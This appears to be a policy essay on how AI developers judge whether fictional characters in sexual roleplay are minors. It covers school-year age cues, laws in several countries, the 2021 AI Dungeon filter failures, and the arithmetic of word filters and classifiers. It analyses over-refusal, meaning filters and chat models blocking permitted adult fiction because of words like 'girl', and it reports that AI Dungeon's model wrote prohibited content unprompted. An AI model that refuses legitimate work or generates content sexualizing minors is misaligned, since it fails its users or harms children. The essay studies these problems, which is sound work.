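These are estimates from the entry rules, not counts of students. Delayed kindergarten and repeated years raise the ages, and skipped grades lower them. Some high-school pupils also take college courses, so a character in a college class may not be a college freshman. Other countries have different schedules, and students in Scotland quite often start university at 17.

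A character known only to be a college freshman is probably but not certainly an adult. A stated age of 18 or 19 is normal for a freshman and isn't by itself a reason for suspicion. If the story gives no age, the model can ask for one before it writes a sexual scene. If the story gives the freshman's age as 17, the character is a minor despite being in college.

### The high-school freshman in OpenAI's Model Spec

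OpenAI's one example under the rule on minors is a user's request for a story about a sexual relationship between a high-school freshman and his math teacher, which the model must refuse. The request gives no age in years and no physical description, and the ambiguous word "freshman" is the only adult-coded term from the previous section that it contains.

The word "high-school" decides this case. If the teacher becomes a neighbor or a classmate, the freshman is still about 14, so the model must still refuse. If "high-school" becomes "college", the student is probably an adult, and the model would consider his exact age and the separate limit on explicit content. If the user writes only "freshman", the request is unclear. "Math teacher" suggests a high school, since a college student would more often have a professor, and the model shouldn't write the scene until the user's meaning is clear.

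"Freshman" can mean a first-year student in high school or college, so the word alone doesn't establish that a character is a minor, but "high-school freshman" does. If a user replaces "high-school" with "college" but the story still has lockers, a homeroom and a parent-teacher conference, the character is still a high-school pupil.

The reply that OpenAI marks as correct is also useful because it includes the fact on which the refusal rests. The model declines scenarios "like a high-school freshman and a teacher" and offers a story without sexual detail about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, which a writer with a serious purpose could use. A user whose story had been misread could also see the mistake and correct it, which a bare refusal wouldn't allow. The reply marked as a violation opens with a harmless phrase about spring break, but the model should not have begun the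 story at all.

### The eighteen-year-old at secondary school

The system should refuse a sexual scene about a character described only as a high-school student, because such a character is a minor about nine times in ten. Under a 1 September cutoff, pupils who are on schedule begin their final year at 17 and turn 18 over the next twelve months. About four in five have turned 18 by mid-June. Averaged over the school year, about 40% of the final-year class is 18, which is about 10% of all pupils in a high school with four classes of equal size.

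Rules that define adulthood by age treat a character as an adult if the story says they are 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) also goes by age, with principles for users aged 13 to 17 that apply whether or not they are still at school. Because it concerns users, it is only weak evidence of how to treat characters.

Another developer could reasonably refuse every sexual scene about a secondary-school pupil, whatever the stated age. A stated age of 18 is easy to add, but the setting still surrounds the character with minors and fills the story with the details of a minor's life. A ban based on the setting is also easier to apply consistently than a judgment about whether a particular 18-year-old is believable. Some stories about the last months of school would lose a sexual scene, which is a real but small loss because the writer can still tell the rest.

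The stricter rule doesn't follow age alone, because it separates an 18-year-old pupil from an 18-year-old who left school last month, though both are equally adult. A developer who adopts it should admit this. The refusal message can state that the product doesn't write sexual scenes about secondary-school pupils, but it shouldn't claim that an 18-year-old is a minor. The developer also shouldn't extend the ban to a college freshman of the same age or to two people in their thirties wearing blazers from a costume shop.

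## Laws and publishing rules on adults portrayed as young

A developer who refuses sexual scenes about 18-year-old pupils goes further than a rule based on age requires. Laws and other companies' rules probably explain some of this caution. A few criminal laws apply to any character who seems to be a child, whatever age the work states, and booksellers and payment companies set their own conditions. A company that offers one model in many countries has an incentive to follow the strictest of these rules.

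Legislators wrote most of these laws with photographs and film in mind, so a law that covers a video of an adult dressed as a schoolgirl may not cover a written story about the same adult.

| Place | Images of adults presented as minors | Written fiction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Largely protected since 2002, unless obscene or marketed as showing real minors | Outside the child-pornography statutes, but obscenity law can apply |
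| Canada | Covered if the image depicts the person as under 18 | Covered if the text mainly describes, for a sexual purpose, unlawful sex with someone under 18 |
| New South Wales, Australia | Covered if the person appears or is implied to be under 16 and the material is offensive | The same test |
| England and Wales | New offences became law in April 2026, though many parts of the Act took effect later or still await a start date | Outside the new image offences, but obscenity law can apply |

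### The United States after Ashcroft

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to sexual images that involved no child. The Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw sets out the two relevant provisions. The first banned any visual depiction that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct, which included computer-made pictures and films with young-looking adult actors. The second banned images advertised or described in a way that gave the impression of showing a minor.

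In its brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Justice Department argued that the law was narrower than it looked because it exempted drawings, paintings and cartoons. Producers who used adult actors also had a defense if they didn't market the result as showing minors.

The court struck down both provisions in 2002. Its earlier decisions had allowed a ban on child pornography because making it abuses a real child, and that reason doesn't apply when no child takes part. The government argued that such images might encourage pedophiles or help them groom victims. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, found this link too indirect, since the government may not ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime. He also observed that teenage sexuality is an old theme in literature, and that the ban could reach a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. The defense for adult actors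 didn't save the law, in part because people charged only with possessing the material couldn't use it.

The justices agreed more widely about adult actors than about computer images. Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion, in the O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, distinguishes "youthful adult pornography" from images made wholly on a computer. She would have kept the ban on the computer images. She joined the majority on adult actors, making that vote 7–2, according to RCFP's *Supreme Court strikes down portions of virtual child porn law*.

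Obscene material remained unprotected after the ruling. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* describes the images at issue as neither obscene nor actual child pornography under the court's earlier decisions. Aronson (2002) made the same point in *The Supreme Court Strikes Down a “Virtual” Child Porn Law* two days after the decision, when some politicians were already calling it a license for pornographers.

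Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with a narrower ban on digital or computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from images of a real minor. A producer who can prove that every performer was an adult has a defense. The Act also created an offense for obscene visual depictions of minors, including drawings and cartoons, even if the child doesn't exist. It also punishes people who promote material as child pornography, whatever the material contains. Congress did not bring back a general ban on depicting adults who look or act young.

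The federal definition of child pornography requires a visual depiction, so a short story can't meet it. Prosecutors can still charge a story as obscene under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A jury must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, that it describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

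Obscenity prosecutions over written stories are rare, but they do happen. In 2008 Karen Fletcher, who ran a subscription website from Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty to federal obscenity charges over stories about the abuse of children. A prosecutor who charged a story about a 25-year-old in a school blazer would have to persuade a jury that it was obscene by the standards that apply to any adult fiction, and the blazer alone would add little to the case.

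Courts are still working out how the 2003 offenses apply to AI. *Harrowing US Court Ruling on AI-Generated CSAM* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a US appeals court found that AI-generated CSAM may be protected when someone possesses it privately. That protection would be of limited use to a developer, whose system produces material and sends it to someone else.

### Canada's definition of written material

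Canada's Criminal Code covers both text and images, but with different wording for each. An image is illegal if it shows explicit sexual activity by a person who is, or "is depicted as being", under 18. An image of an adult actor playing a 15-year-old can therefore be illegal. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the test is whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person as under 18, regardless of the maker's intent.

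Written material is illegal if it advocates sexual crimes against minors or if its dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of criminal sexual activity with a person under 18. The court in *Sharpe* held that such a person can be imaginary. But the clause on descriptions lacks the phrase "depicted as", so it is harder to apply to a character who is stated to be 24 but written as a child. A prosecutor would have to argue that the stated age is a sham and that the character is really a minor.

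The "dominant characteristic" requirement protects much serious fiction, since a novel with one scene of abuse is mostly about other things. The law also provides a defense for work that has a legitimate purpose related to art, education, science, medicine or the administration of justice and poses no undue risk of harm to minors. *Sharpe* added an exception for text or drawings that people create alone and keep entirely to themselves. A roleplay with a commercial chatbot probably doesn't qualify, because a company's system writes half of it.

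Despite these protections, the Quebec novelist Yvan Godbout was charged in 2019 and tried over a horror novel that included the sexual abuse of a child. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and held parts of the law on written material unconstitutional, though that ruling does not bind courts in other provinces. Godbout's character was plainly a child, and he had portrayed the abuse as horrific. For developers, the case is more a warning about the harm a wrong accusation can do than a guide to handling adult characters.

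### The Australian novel with an 18-year-old character

A Sydney court has considered a case about a written character whose stated age is 18. Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive for a Christian charity, wrote *Daddy's Little Toy* under the name Tori Woods. The 210-page novel is about an 18-year-old woman who roleplays as a toddler in a sexual relationship with her father's 45-year-old friend. Mastrosa sent it to 21 advance readers in March 2025. Bolza reported in *Christian erotic author wrote child abuse fiction*, for the Australian Associated Press, that police searched her home after a complaint and found 16 printed copies.

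Prosecutors charged her with producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material. The definition in New South Wales's *Crimes Act 1900* (AustLII) covers material that "depicts or describes" sexual activity by someone who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child". Reasonable people would also have to regard the material as offensive in all the circumstances. Literary merit counts in that judgment but isn't a separate defense, unlike artistic purpose in Canada.

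Her barrister, Margaret Cunneen, argued that the character was 18 throughout. Mastrosa maintained that the book showed roleplay between adults, according to Bolza's *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*. In February 2026 the magistrate, Bree Chisholm, found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges. The Independent's *‘Offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse material, judge rules* gives the most detailed account of the reasoning. Chisholm accepted that the book repeatedly gave the character's age as 18 but held that it still implied a child. The character talked, dressed and behaved like a very young child, and the book used this language and description during the sexual activity. Chisholm said readers were left with a mental image of a man and a young child.

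The man in the novel also calls the woman "baby girl". The endearment proves nothing alone, but it was one detail among many in a book whose cover spelled out the title in toy alphabet blocks. The novel carried a warning about infantilization, which could suggest that the author saw her subject as an adult kink, but it also confirms that childlikeness was the sexual point. A court is unlikely to see a much clearer case of childlike emphasis. This reasoning would not have applied to the nurse and the architect.

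In April 2026 Chisholm convicted Mastrosa and imposed an 18-month community corrections order, which she serves outside prison. The maximum sentence was ten years' imprisonment. Bolza's *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book* reported that the court also placed her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. Mastrosa immediately appealed against both the conviction and the sentence. In late May, 1News' *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* (2026) reported that the appeal would be heard at Parramatta District Court in June. The verdict could therefore be reversed, and even if it stands, a magistrate's decision doesn't bind other courts.

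Mondaq's *What is the Meaning of Child Abuse Material* explains that the state law defines a "child" as someone under 16. A court therefore could not convict anyone under that law over a character who seemed 17. Australian federal law sets the age at 18, and its offenses cover material sent over the internet, including descriptions in words, so a company that runs a chatbot has more reason to worry about the federal offenses.

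### The United Kingdom's new offenses

Baroness Gabby Bertin published an independent review of pornography for the British government in February 2025. She objected that websites could lawfully show material that the BBFC, Britain's film classifier, would refuse to pass on a disc sold in a licensed sex shop, and she recommended applying the BBFC's standard online. The BBFC's guidelines exclude material likely to encourage an interest in sexual abuse, and their examples include adults roleplaying as non-adults. The guidelines cover dialogue as well as pictures, but only dialogue in a film or video.

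The government had introduced its Crime and Policing Bill that same month, but it added the provisions on imitation much later. Ministers tabled amendments on incest pornography and on adults roleplaying as children on 10 April 2026, according to Family Law's *Government introduces new criminal offences targeting harmful pornography and public sexual harassment* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April. Section 106 of the Act contains the offense on incest and step-incest, and section 107 contains the one on adults roleplaying as children, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The penalty is a five-year sentence, according to the headline of Rivera's *Five-year sentences* (2026).

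Section 106 covers possession and publication of pornography that shows penetrative sex between people who a reasonable person would think are relatives or are pretending to be. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the offense also covers depictions of step-relations in which at least one of the two is, or is pretending to be, under 18. A video about step-siblings aged 34 and 36 who act their age would fall outside the offense, so the new law doesn't treat a step-relation as a sign of childhood.

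The roleplay offense appears to use a lower age. LGfL's *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools* describes it as covering adults who play children under 16. If so, section 107 would not cover an actor who plays a 17-year-old pupil, though section 106 could apply if the partner plays a stepfather. AI developers who set their minimum age at 18 are stricter than this part of the Act.

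The two offenses may not be in force yet. According to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 New Offences*, some of the Act's offenses already apply and a second group took effect on 29 June 2026, but many need further regulations before they take effect.

Neither offense appears to apply to prose. Section 106, which adds to a 2008 statute on extreme pornography, concerns a "pornographic image", and section 107 belongs to the same group of measures. An older British offense, on drawings and other non-photographic images of children, also requires an image. Its test for whether a figure counts as a child resembles the Australian one. A figure counts if the predominant impression is of a child, even when some of its physical features are adult.

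Text falls under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which applies to work that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The Act allows a defense of public good, for example on literary grounds. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending such text to one person could count as publishing it, in a case about a private online chat where two people exchanged written fantasies about abusing children. That chat is closer to roleplay with a chatbot than anything in the 2026 Act, although its fantasies were openly about children.

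### Booksellers and card networks

Commercial rules can be stricter than the criminal law and harder to predict. Amazon's book guidelines ban content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. They also ban "pornography", although the store sells a great deal of erotica, and Amazon reserves the right to reject anything it considers inappropriate. Authors who publish through Kindle must declare whether the cover or title is sexually explicit. The guidelines don't explain how Amazon would judge a novel about a 19-year-old freshman, so a cautious author will keep words such as "teen" out of the title even when the book is acceptable.

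Smashwords, a distributor of self-published e-books, requires every character in an erotic scene to be at least 18. Since 2017 it has also asked erotica authors to declare certain taboo themes, including sex between step-relations, so each retailer can choose what to stock.

Payment companies helped bring about these rules. In February 2012 PayPal told Smashwords to remove erotica about incest, rape, bestiality and underage characters or lose access to PayPal. Writers and civil-liberties groups protested that a payment company was censoring lawful books. The next month PayPal narrowed its policy to individual e-books with potentially illegal images and exempted text-only books.

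Since October 2021, Mastercard has required adult websites to verify the age and identity of every person shown and of everyone who uploads material, and to review content before publishing it. The age checks establish how old a young-looking performer is, but a site can't run them on a fictional character.

A broader Mastercard standard does cover fiction. It bars the sale of anything patently offensive that lacks serious artistic value, and lists the sexual exploitation of a minor as an example. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult titles after a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout. Valve, which runs Steam, said that payment intermediaries had cited this standard. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed lawful purchases. Itch.io hid its adult works from search while it reviewed them, including many that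 nobody had complained about. A store that fears losing its payment service has little reason to study each character's age, and an AI company that sells subscriptions by card faces the same pressure.

### The dispute over imitation

Supporters of the British and Australian measures say that imitating childhood in sexual material is harmful even when everyone involved is an adult. Milijana Masanovic, the prosecutor in the Mastrosa case, argued that the novel normalized child abuse material and fuelled the market for exploitation. A speaker in the House of Lords said the case for action on pornography was already conclusive and described the industry as rife with coercion (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

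Preventing the coercion of performers is a strong reason to regulate filmed pornography, but written stories have no performers. The case for regulating text has to rely on its disputed effects on readers and on groomed children, and the US Supreme Court found that kind of claim too indirect in 2002.

Opponents argue that a couple who dress as pupils harm nobody, and neither do the women in Rehor's survey who had taken part in age-regression play. If the conduct is lawful, they say, a description or film of it should be too. They add that a test based on impressions does not give writers enough warning of what is prohibited. Mastrosa had given her character an adult age and put warnings on her book, which 21 people had read in advance. Cunneen told the court that Mastrosa had set out to write erotica and had made a mistake. Mastrosa lost her job and received death threats over the book.

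Supporters have a good answer to the argument from adult conduct. Unlike a couple in costume, a written character is only as adult as the text makes her. If every line of a sexual scene describes a toddler, stating on an earlier page that she is 18 does not make her an adult. A law that accepted the stated age would be easy to evade, and a stricter one would do little harm to literature.

The best reply from the other side is that such a test is hard to limit. A magistrate could apply it fairly to an extreme book, but the next complaint may concern a short woman with a soft voice, or a 19-year-old student who sleeps with a stuffed toy. O'Connor would have let the government ban realistic computer images, but not pornography with adults who look young. Even a writer who would win in court may drop the scene rather than face arrest, and Godbout was acquitted only after a prosecution that lasted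 more than a year.

For written roleplay, the supporters are right that a stated age can't settle the matter alone. Their argument is weaker as a justification for criminal punishment, because the harm is uncertain and the penalty is severe. A developer has an easier decision than a court, because refusing a scene built around childlike traits only deprives the user of that scene. The developer can reasonably refuse it without deciding whether its author belongs on a sex offender register. This doesn't justify refusing every scene with a school blazer or a stepbrother, since even the British offenses, among the broadest of the new laws, don't cover step-relations who are adults and act as adults.

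## Word filters and how much a single cue proves

A word filter only compares the text of a message with a list, so it can't distinguish a school blazer at a costume party from one in a classroom. It uses little enough compute to run on every message, and the developer can trace each refusal to the words that caused it, which is much harder with a trained classifier.

### From a list to a refusal

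Suppose a developer relies on a word filter alone to block sexual content involving minors, and the filter checks the romance between the nurse and the architect. In the newest message, the architect kisses the nurse and calls her "girl".

1. The developer has written two lists. One contains sexual and romantic terms, and a cautious version includes "kiss". The other contains youth terms such as "girl", "boy", "teen" and "school", along with any age below 18.
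2. The software searches the message for every entry and finds one match on each list.
3. A proximity rule measures the distance between the two matches. If a sexual term and a youth term occur within a set number of words, the rule fires.
4. The filter takes the action that the developer has attached to the rule. It may block the message, cut off the reply, send the conversation to a human reviewer or suspend the account.

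Either list alone would block too much. Blocking every youth term would stop a story about a family breakfast, and blocking every sexual term would stop all love scenes between adults. Words close together often concern the same person, so distance serves as a rough substitute for analyzing the grammar. A wider window catches more violations, but also more unrelated pairs of words.

If the search in step 2 looks for letters anywhere in the text, "teen" matches "canteen" and also "nineteen", which is an adult age. AI Dungeon, a text game in which players write stories with a language model, once let players ban words from the model's replies. According to Latitude's *What happened to Banned Words?*, a ban on "car" could also suppress "cartoon", "carry" and "scar". That tool had nothing to do with child safety, but it matched fragments of words, as a careless filter does. Matching whole words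 avoids these false matches, though the developer must then list every plural and compound.

Better matching doesn't fix the rule itself, which has three faults:

- It ignores whom the word describes. A woman of 40 may take her boy to school and then kiss her husband in the kitchen. "Boy" really does mean a child here, but he has no part in the kiss.
- It ignores what a number counts. A whisky can be twelve years old, and so can a marriage.
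- It ignores what the story said earlier. If the filter checks one message at a time, it never encounters the opening lines that put the nurse and the architect in their thirties. This fault also causes missed violations, because a later message about a character whom the story introduced as a child may contain no youth term at all.

A developer can patch individual mistakes, for example by exempting whisky. But the next user will write about something else, and each exemption is another rule that somebody has to check for gaps.

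### AI Dungeon in 2021

The best-known failure of such a filter began with real abuse of AI Dungeon, a game that the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, its most powerful language model at the time. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI made most customers, but not Latitude, use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content. Stories about sex between adults became a popular use of the game.

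In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Altman told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* gives a somewhat different account. It says the company became aware in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and started the talks with OpenAI itself. Both companies agree that the material existed and had to stop.

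OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit the material explicitly. According to Latitude, OpenAI offered it a choice between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's own, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude chose to build one, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

Latitude switched on a test version of its filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business. Some players of adult stories began to get an error message that the AI didn't know what to say. Latitude explained the change in a blog post the next day. Its ban covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors and fantasy content that sexualized "those who appear to be minors", so it applied to apparent age as well as stated age.

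Players soon found false positives. The famous one, as TechSpot gives it, was "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". "Turn on" also has a sexual sense, so a proximity rule working as designed could have flagged the sentence, though that is a guess about the cause. Another player shared a flagged line that asked whether someone had found a British boy in a green jacket.

Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported two more cases from one player. In the first, the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. In the second, the player's character was a mother, and the filter kept the AI from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, said these flags were errors.

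The filter also missed real violations, and Vice reported that some players posted screenshots of them. These complaints aren't enough to estimate how often either error occurred, but they show that the filter could flag laptops and goodbyes and still miss the scenes it was meant to catch.

### Private stories, bans and a leak

Latitude's staff read flagged content, including private stories, to improve the system and enforce the rules. Readers were supposed to stop if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, they could go through the user's other stories. Walton said this happened in very few cases. But even a false positive meant a stranger had read part of something private. One player told Vice that they used the game to work through their own experience of sexual assault as a child.

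A security flaw made the privacy problem worse. A player who discovered it was able to download several hundred thousand stories from four days in April. In a sample of 188,000, he found that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content, according to Wired. If about a third of all stories contain sexual terms, a proximity rule's list of sexual terms does little to narrow the search, and the rule's accuracy depends mostly on its youth terms.

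The first version of the filter could also ban players automatically, and Latitude admits it banned some by mistake. Players then found unsafe material in the stories the company had used to train its model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the underlying OpenAI model contained unsafe data too, so the AI kept writing prohibited content unprompted. Some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Unlike in the laptop case, the filter may have judged the text correctly here, but Latitude punished players for what the AI wrote.

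Human review also failed. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor at Taskup, a firm working for OpenAI's data-labeling vendor. The contractor's job was to label text so that OpenAI could identify sexual content involving children. OpenAI had shared AI Dungeon data for this purpose without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and it stopped sending samples to the vendor after the leak.

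### The change of August 2021

Latitude stopped reading stories manually in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a new arrangement with OpenAI that Latitude announced in the middle of that month. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player as before. That model ran more slowly, but its filters enforced only Latitude's content policy.

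The new arrangement changed only what happened after OpenAI's word-matching or classification flagged a request. A player who wrote about an old laptop now got a slower reply instead of an error. This was a sensible fix for violence or sex between adults, which Latitude allowed, but for a scene that sexualized a child it was safe only if the second model had an effective safeguard of its own, because sending a refused request to another model does not make it more acceptable.

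Latitude later shifted its moderation from players to the AI's output. By 2024, according to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generated several replies to each input, so if one failed the filter, the player could receive another. The company no longer flagged, suspended or banned anyone for private single-player stories. Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?* lists the sexual exploitation of children as the only intended trigger.

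With this approach, a false positive does the player almost no harm, because they may never notice it. The drawback for child protection is that someone can keep asking for prohibited scenes in private without consequence, so the filter on the replies has to work every time.

### What a match proves

Latitude's players could see that matching a laptop as a child was a mistake. Even a correct match on "girl" proves little, but this is harder to see without some arithmetic. All the figures from here on are invented and describe no real product.

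In a hypothetical set of 100,000 roleplay conversations, 500 sexualize a minor and 99,500 are permitted. The base rate, the share of violations before considering any cue, is 0.5%. The table compares two cues. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are violations.

| Cue (invented figures) | Permitted conversations that contain it | Violating conversations that contain it | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
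|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Girl" | 59,700 (60%) | 400 (80%) | 0.67% | 1.33 |
| A character's primary-school grade | About 100 (0.1%) | 200 (40%) | 67% | 400 |

The word "girl" appears in four out of five violations, but also in three out of five permitted conversations, which are far more common. In 100,000 conversations, a filter for the word flags 400 violations and 59,700 permitted conversations, or about 149 false positives for each violation. A match raises the probability of a violation from 0.5% to only 0.67%.

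The likelihood ratio gives the same answer by a shorter route. Before the match, the odds of a violation are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio.

The odds become about 1 to 149 for "girl" and about 2 to 1 for the primary-school grade, a probability of 67%.

The grade is much better evidence, but it appears in only 40% of violations, so a filter that relied on it would miss the other 300. A third of its flags would also be wrong, and some of those might come from a romance about a third-grade teacher or a couple discussing their son's homework. A match is ample reason to check the conversation, but an automatic ban would apply to about 100 innocent conversations as well as the 200 violations.

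Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the developer tests "girl" on 500 violating and 500 permitted conversations, the filter flags 400 of the violating ones and 300 of the permitted ones, so its precision is 57%. In the imagined product, where violations are much rarer, the same filter has a precision of 0.67%. The likelihood ratio is 1.33 in both cases. Similarly, if only 50 of the 100,000 conversations were violations, precision for the primary-school grade would fall from 67% to about 17%, although its likelihood ratio would stay the same.

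### Several weak cues together

A defender of word filters can reply that no sensible system relies on "girl" alone. Suppose a conversation also contains the word "student", with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a school uniform, with a ratio of 3. Multiplying these by the 1.33 for "girl" gives a combined ratio of 6. The odds rise from 1:199 to 6:199, a probability of 2.9%, which is nearly six times the base rate even though each cue proves little separately.

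Multiplying the ratios is valid only if one cue doesn't make the others more likely, both among permitted conversations and among violating ones. Cues in adult fiction tend not to be independent in this way. A writer who chooses a costume scene with a teacher and a student gets the uniform, the word "student" and probably "girl" from that one decision, so multiplying the three ratios counts the decision three times.

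How much this matters depends on how often the cues appear together in each group. Suppose the uniform appears in 2% of permitted conversations and 6% of violating ones, and "student" appears in 20% and 30%. The table gives the number of conversations with all three cues under four assumptions.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Permitted, all three cues | Violating, all three cues | Probability of a violation |
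|---|---|---|---|
| Cues are independent in both groups | 239 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Every uniform comes with the other two cues, in both groups | 1,990 | 30 | 1.5% |
| They come together only in permitted text | 1,990 | 7 | 0.4% |
| They come together only in violating text | 239 | 30 | 11% |

In the third row, the three cues together are a slight sign that the conversation is permitted, since 0.4% is below the base rate. This could happen with a familiar adult setup that violating stories rarely follow. The fourth row shows that the error can also run in the other direction, so a developer can't assume that cues appearing together always make a scene more innocent. The only way to find out is to count the combinations in labeled text, which adding up points for each suspicious word doesn't do.

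### Why a developer might refuse at one percent

Refusing on weak evidence may still be justified. A developer who counts a missed violation (*M*) as 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (*F*) should refuse when the probability of a violation exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), which is 1/101, or about 1%.

The scene with three independent cues, at 2.9%, is well above that. A filter that refuses all such scenes will be wrong about 97% of the time and still do less harm than one that allows them. Refusing all 246 conversations would block 239 of them wrongly. Allowing them all would let through 7 violations, which count as much as 700 wrongful refusals. So a writer who complains that nearly all of these refusals block innocent stories may be right, but that doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

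I find this the best argument for caution, because it grants that the evidence is weak.

Its weakness is that it depends entirely on counting a miss as 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a figure nobody has measured. At that figure, "girl" alone doesn't justify a refusal, because the probability of a violation is only 0.67%. A refusal would be justified only if a miss counted more than about 149 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Above about 398 times, the same reasoning would also refuse conversations without "girl", because 100 of those 39,900 are violations too. The case for blocking the word therefore holds only between those two values, and blocking it would stop 60% of all permitted conversations.

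### Reading further before deciding

The cost formula compares refusing with allowing, assuming the evidence is fixed. A system can usually also read more of the conversation first, and so change the probability before the developer applies any threshold.

Suppose that software rechecks the 60,100 conversations that contain "girl" for credible evidence that the characters are adults, such as stated ages that fit their jobs and histories. It finds such evidence in 90% of the permitted conversations and 5% of the violating ones, allows those conversations, and refuses the rest. If a miss again counts as 100 wrongful refusals, the three policies compare as follows.

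| Policy for conversations with "girl" (invented figures) | Wrongful refusals | Missed violations | Total cost, in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 59,700 | 0 | 59,700 |
| Allow all | 0 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Read further, then decide | 5,970 | 20 | 7,970 |

Reading further also divides the scenes with three cues into two groups. If the evidence of adulthood is independent of those cues, the probability of a violation falls from 2.9% to about 0.2% in scenes where the software finds that evidence and rises to about 22% in scenes where it doesn't. The nurse and the architect would be in the first group even if they had dressed up as pupils. For the second group, the system would either ask for the characters' ages or refuse, and it would have much better reason to refuse than before.

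A cautious developer can object that the 5% is too optimistic, since people who want prohibited scenes have a motive to add adult ages. Suppose the software finds apparent evidence of adulthood in half of the violating conversations. A system that reads further would then miss 200 violations among the conversations with "girl", for a total loss of 25,970, which is still lower than either alternative. But a scene with the three cues would still have about a 1.6% probability of being a violation after the software had found an adult age, so a system with a 1% threshold should still refuse it. The benefit of reading further therefore depends on how well the software can tell a believable adult from a child who has been given an adult's age.

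Reading the conversation has drawbacks too, such as computing time and delay. Privacy is a smaller obstacle than the anger at Latitude might suggest, because much of that anger was about staff reading private stories. A language model already processes the conversation to continue it, and an automatic check needn't show the text to anyone. When a story is too long for the model to process whole, the software can keep a short record of each character's age and send it with the newest message.

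## Trained classifiers and the model's own refusals

Software that evaluates whole conversations usually relies on a trained classifier. Developers give it thousands of texts labeled as violating or permitted, and a training program adjusts it until its outputs match the labels. From these examples, it can learn that "nineteen" is an age and that a whisky is not a character. But if the word "girl" separates the two groups of texts well enough, the classifier can learn to react to it almost as crudely as a word filter.

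### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer collects 1,000 conversations that sexualize minors and 1,000 permitted ones. "Girl" appears in 800 of the violating conversations. The permitted ones come from everyday chatbot use, mostly recipes, emails and homework, so only 20 of them contain the word. In this training set "girl" has a likelihood ratio of 40, and a classifier using only this word would give any conversation containing it a 98% probability of being a violation.

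If the developer had taken the permitted conversations from adult roleplay, the probability would have been only 57%, as in the earlier test with equal numbers of each kind. The labels were correct in both cases, so the error comes from choosing permitted examples that don't resemble the fiction the classifier will later screen.

Modern classifiers can use grammar and context, but training rewards them only for predicting the right labels. If "girl" and "school" near a kiss already predict the label, identifying who is kissing whom does little to improve accuracy in training. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut because it works on the training data but fails elsewhere. A stated age can also become a shortcut. Some people give characters adult ages in prohibited scenes, while harmless text such as recipes rarely mentions that anyone is 18, so a classifier could learn to treat "she is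 18" as evidence of a violation.

Dixon and colleagues documented the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments, using about 128,000 posts from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, largely because people used it as an insult. The classifier then gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements in which people described themselves as gay.

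To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added several thousand passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on template sentences in which only the identity word changed. The bias fell, and the classifier still detected toxic comments as well as before.

A developer could do the same with permitted romances that contain "girl", "petite" or "student", but preparing the examples would take more work. Dixon and colleagues could assume that an encyclopedia article wasn't toxic, but an erotic story containing "girl" may not be about adults, so someone has to read the stories. Each violation mislabeled as permitted would teach the classifier to miss others like it. The developer also needs violations that contain none of the usual words, and violations with an adult age attached, or the classifier will learn to treat the absence of those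 words or a stated adult age as a sign that a story is permitted.

### Exaggerated refusals in chat models

A chat model can develop the same habit without a separate classifier. Developers train it partly on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. If an alarming word appears in many of the refused requests and few of the answered ones, the model can learn to associate the word itself with refusing.

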